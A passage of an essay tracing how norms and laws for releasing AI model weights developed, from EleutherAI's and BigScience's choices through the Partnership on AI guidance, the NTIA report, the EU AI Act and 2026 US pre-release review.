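EleutherAI wrote in 2021 that its members had discussed the risks at length and were "quite certain" that releasing a model like GPT-3 would do more good than harm. Phang and colleagues recall that the early members wanted the dangers of such models studied publicly instead of hidden inside companies. The public could examine the model, but only after a small group of volunteers had made an irreversible decision on everyone's behalf. BigScience involved many more people in its decision, though they had all joined a project that had planned from the start to release its model.

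Liang and colleagues objected to calling this kind of access "democratization", a word Meta had put in the title of its announcement. They argued that democracy means making decisions together through fair procedures, and Shevlane had drawn much the same distinction. The criticism is fair, but neither proposal gave the public a vote. A board of experts would have been more accountable than a company's staff, though not by as much as the word "democracy" suggests.

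### Looking back in 2023

In a February 2023 paper that set out six levels of access, Solaiman wrote that there was still "no standards body or default convener" for these discussions. Solaiman, who worked at Hugging Face and had earlier worked on GPT-2's staged release at OpenAI, thanked people from several of the rival camps for their comments.

The paper offers a way to compare releases but doesn't recommend a level of release. It treats hosting and gating as separate decisions, which people often confuse. A developer can open a hosted service to everyone, as OpenAI did with ChatGPT, or let only approved people download the weights, as Meta did with OPT-175B. As an example of public review, Solaiman describes Galactica, a language model for science that Meta put online as a demonstration in 2022 and withdrew within three days, after people pointed out how easily it could produce disinformation.

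Solaiman wanted a new independent body to bring the different sides together, more public money for researchers without large computers, and laws requiring documentation and audits of high-risk releases. Others adopted Solaiman's vocabulary faster than they set up the proposed institutions. At a later workshop run by Princeton and Stanford, speakers described a gradient between open and closed models, according to Stanford HAI's *How to Promote Responsible Open Foundation Models*. One speaker warned that releasing highly capable systems is "not costless".

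### From voluntary norms to government rules

Nobody seems to have set up the Stanford board. In December 2023, Stanford HAI's *Governing Open Foundation Models* named Meta, Mistral, Hugging Face, EleutherAI and others as developers that frequently released models openly.

In 2023 the Partnership on AI moved from advising on publishing research to advising on releasing models. Its voluntary *Deployment Guidance* gave recommendations by type of model and type of release, so developers could look up their own case. For the most capable models, it advised starting with staged release and restricted access. The Partnership on AI invited public comments until January 2024 and planned a revised version for that spring.

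The US government then asked whether it should restrict open weights. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the Commerce Department, ran the consultation in which OpenAI described catching state-linked hackers. In another submission, the Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil liberties group, pointed out that open models allow wider and more varied uses than closed ones, whose use depends on the developer's permission (CDT, 2024).

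In July 2024 the NTIA's report, *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights*, recommended no restrictions for the time being, but said the government should collect evidence and be ready to act if the danger grew. The NTIA based this on marginal risk, meaning the harm that open weights add to what people could do anyway. The Partnership on AI had similarly advised researchers in 2021 to concentrate on what their own work newly made possible, and EleutherAI had defended GPT-NeoX-20B on similar grounds. Now a government agency was applying the test, and it could change its answer as models improved.

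The European Union made some of these norms law. Its AI Act excuses developers of open models from some of the documentation it requires, but they must still publish a summary of their training data and have a policy on copyright. The exemption applies only to models with public weights and a licence that lets people use, change and share them, so it wouldn't cover a model released like OPT-175B. It also doesn't apply to models that pose "systemic risk", which the law presumes of any model trained with more than 10^25 operations. That is about 26 times BLOOM's training compute, and no open model of 2022 would have come close. Developers of models above this threshold must test them for serious risks, reduce those risks and report serious incidents.

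Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to evaluate such models itself, restrict their sale and fine their developers, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%* (2026). The Commission has the power that the Stanford board lacked. But restricting an open model does little once people have downloaded it, so review matters most before release.

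In a June 2026 executive order, the US government asked developers to let it examine their best models for up to 30 days before release, but said this was not a licensing requirement. That month the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which became available again on 1 July. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) argues that the result is a licensing system in practice. Anthropic could comply because it ran the models on servers it controlled, the advantage Shevlane had claimed for structured access.

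Liang and colleagues would have found this review much too secretive, because they wanted proposals and decisions to be public unless there was a strong reason for confidentiality. In November 2026 the administration was refusing to release information about its testing framework (The Information, *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*, 2026).

Monitored access through an API has lasted best of the norms that developers discussed in 2022, because it also earns money. Staged release continues too, and in 2026 OpenAI at first limited access to GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Developers have mostly stopped vetting researchers before sending them weights. Meta dropped its case-by-case review of research proposals with Llama 2, and many developers now let anyone download their open models. Companies have also become less willing to report training compute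 and data, which the Partnership and Meta both treated as part of responsible publication.

Independent review is only now becoming compulsory in some places. Illinois will require large developers of frontier models to undergo annual outside audits from 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). The auditors will examine the companies, but researchers still have no independent board to turn to when a company refuses them access to a model.
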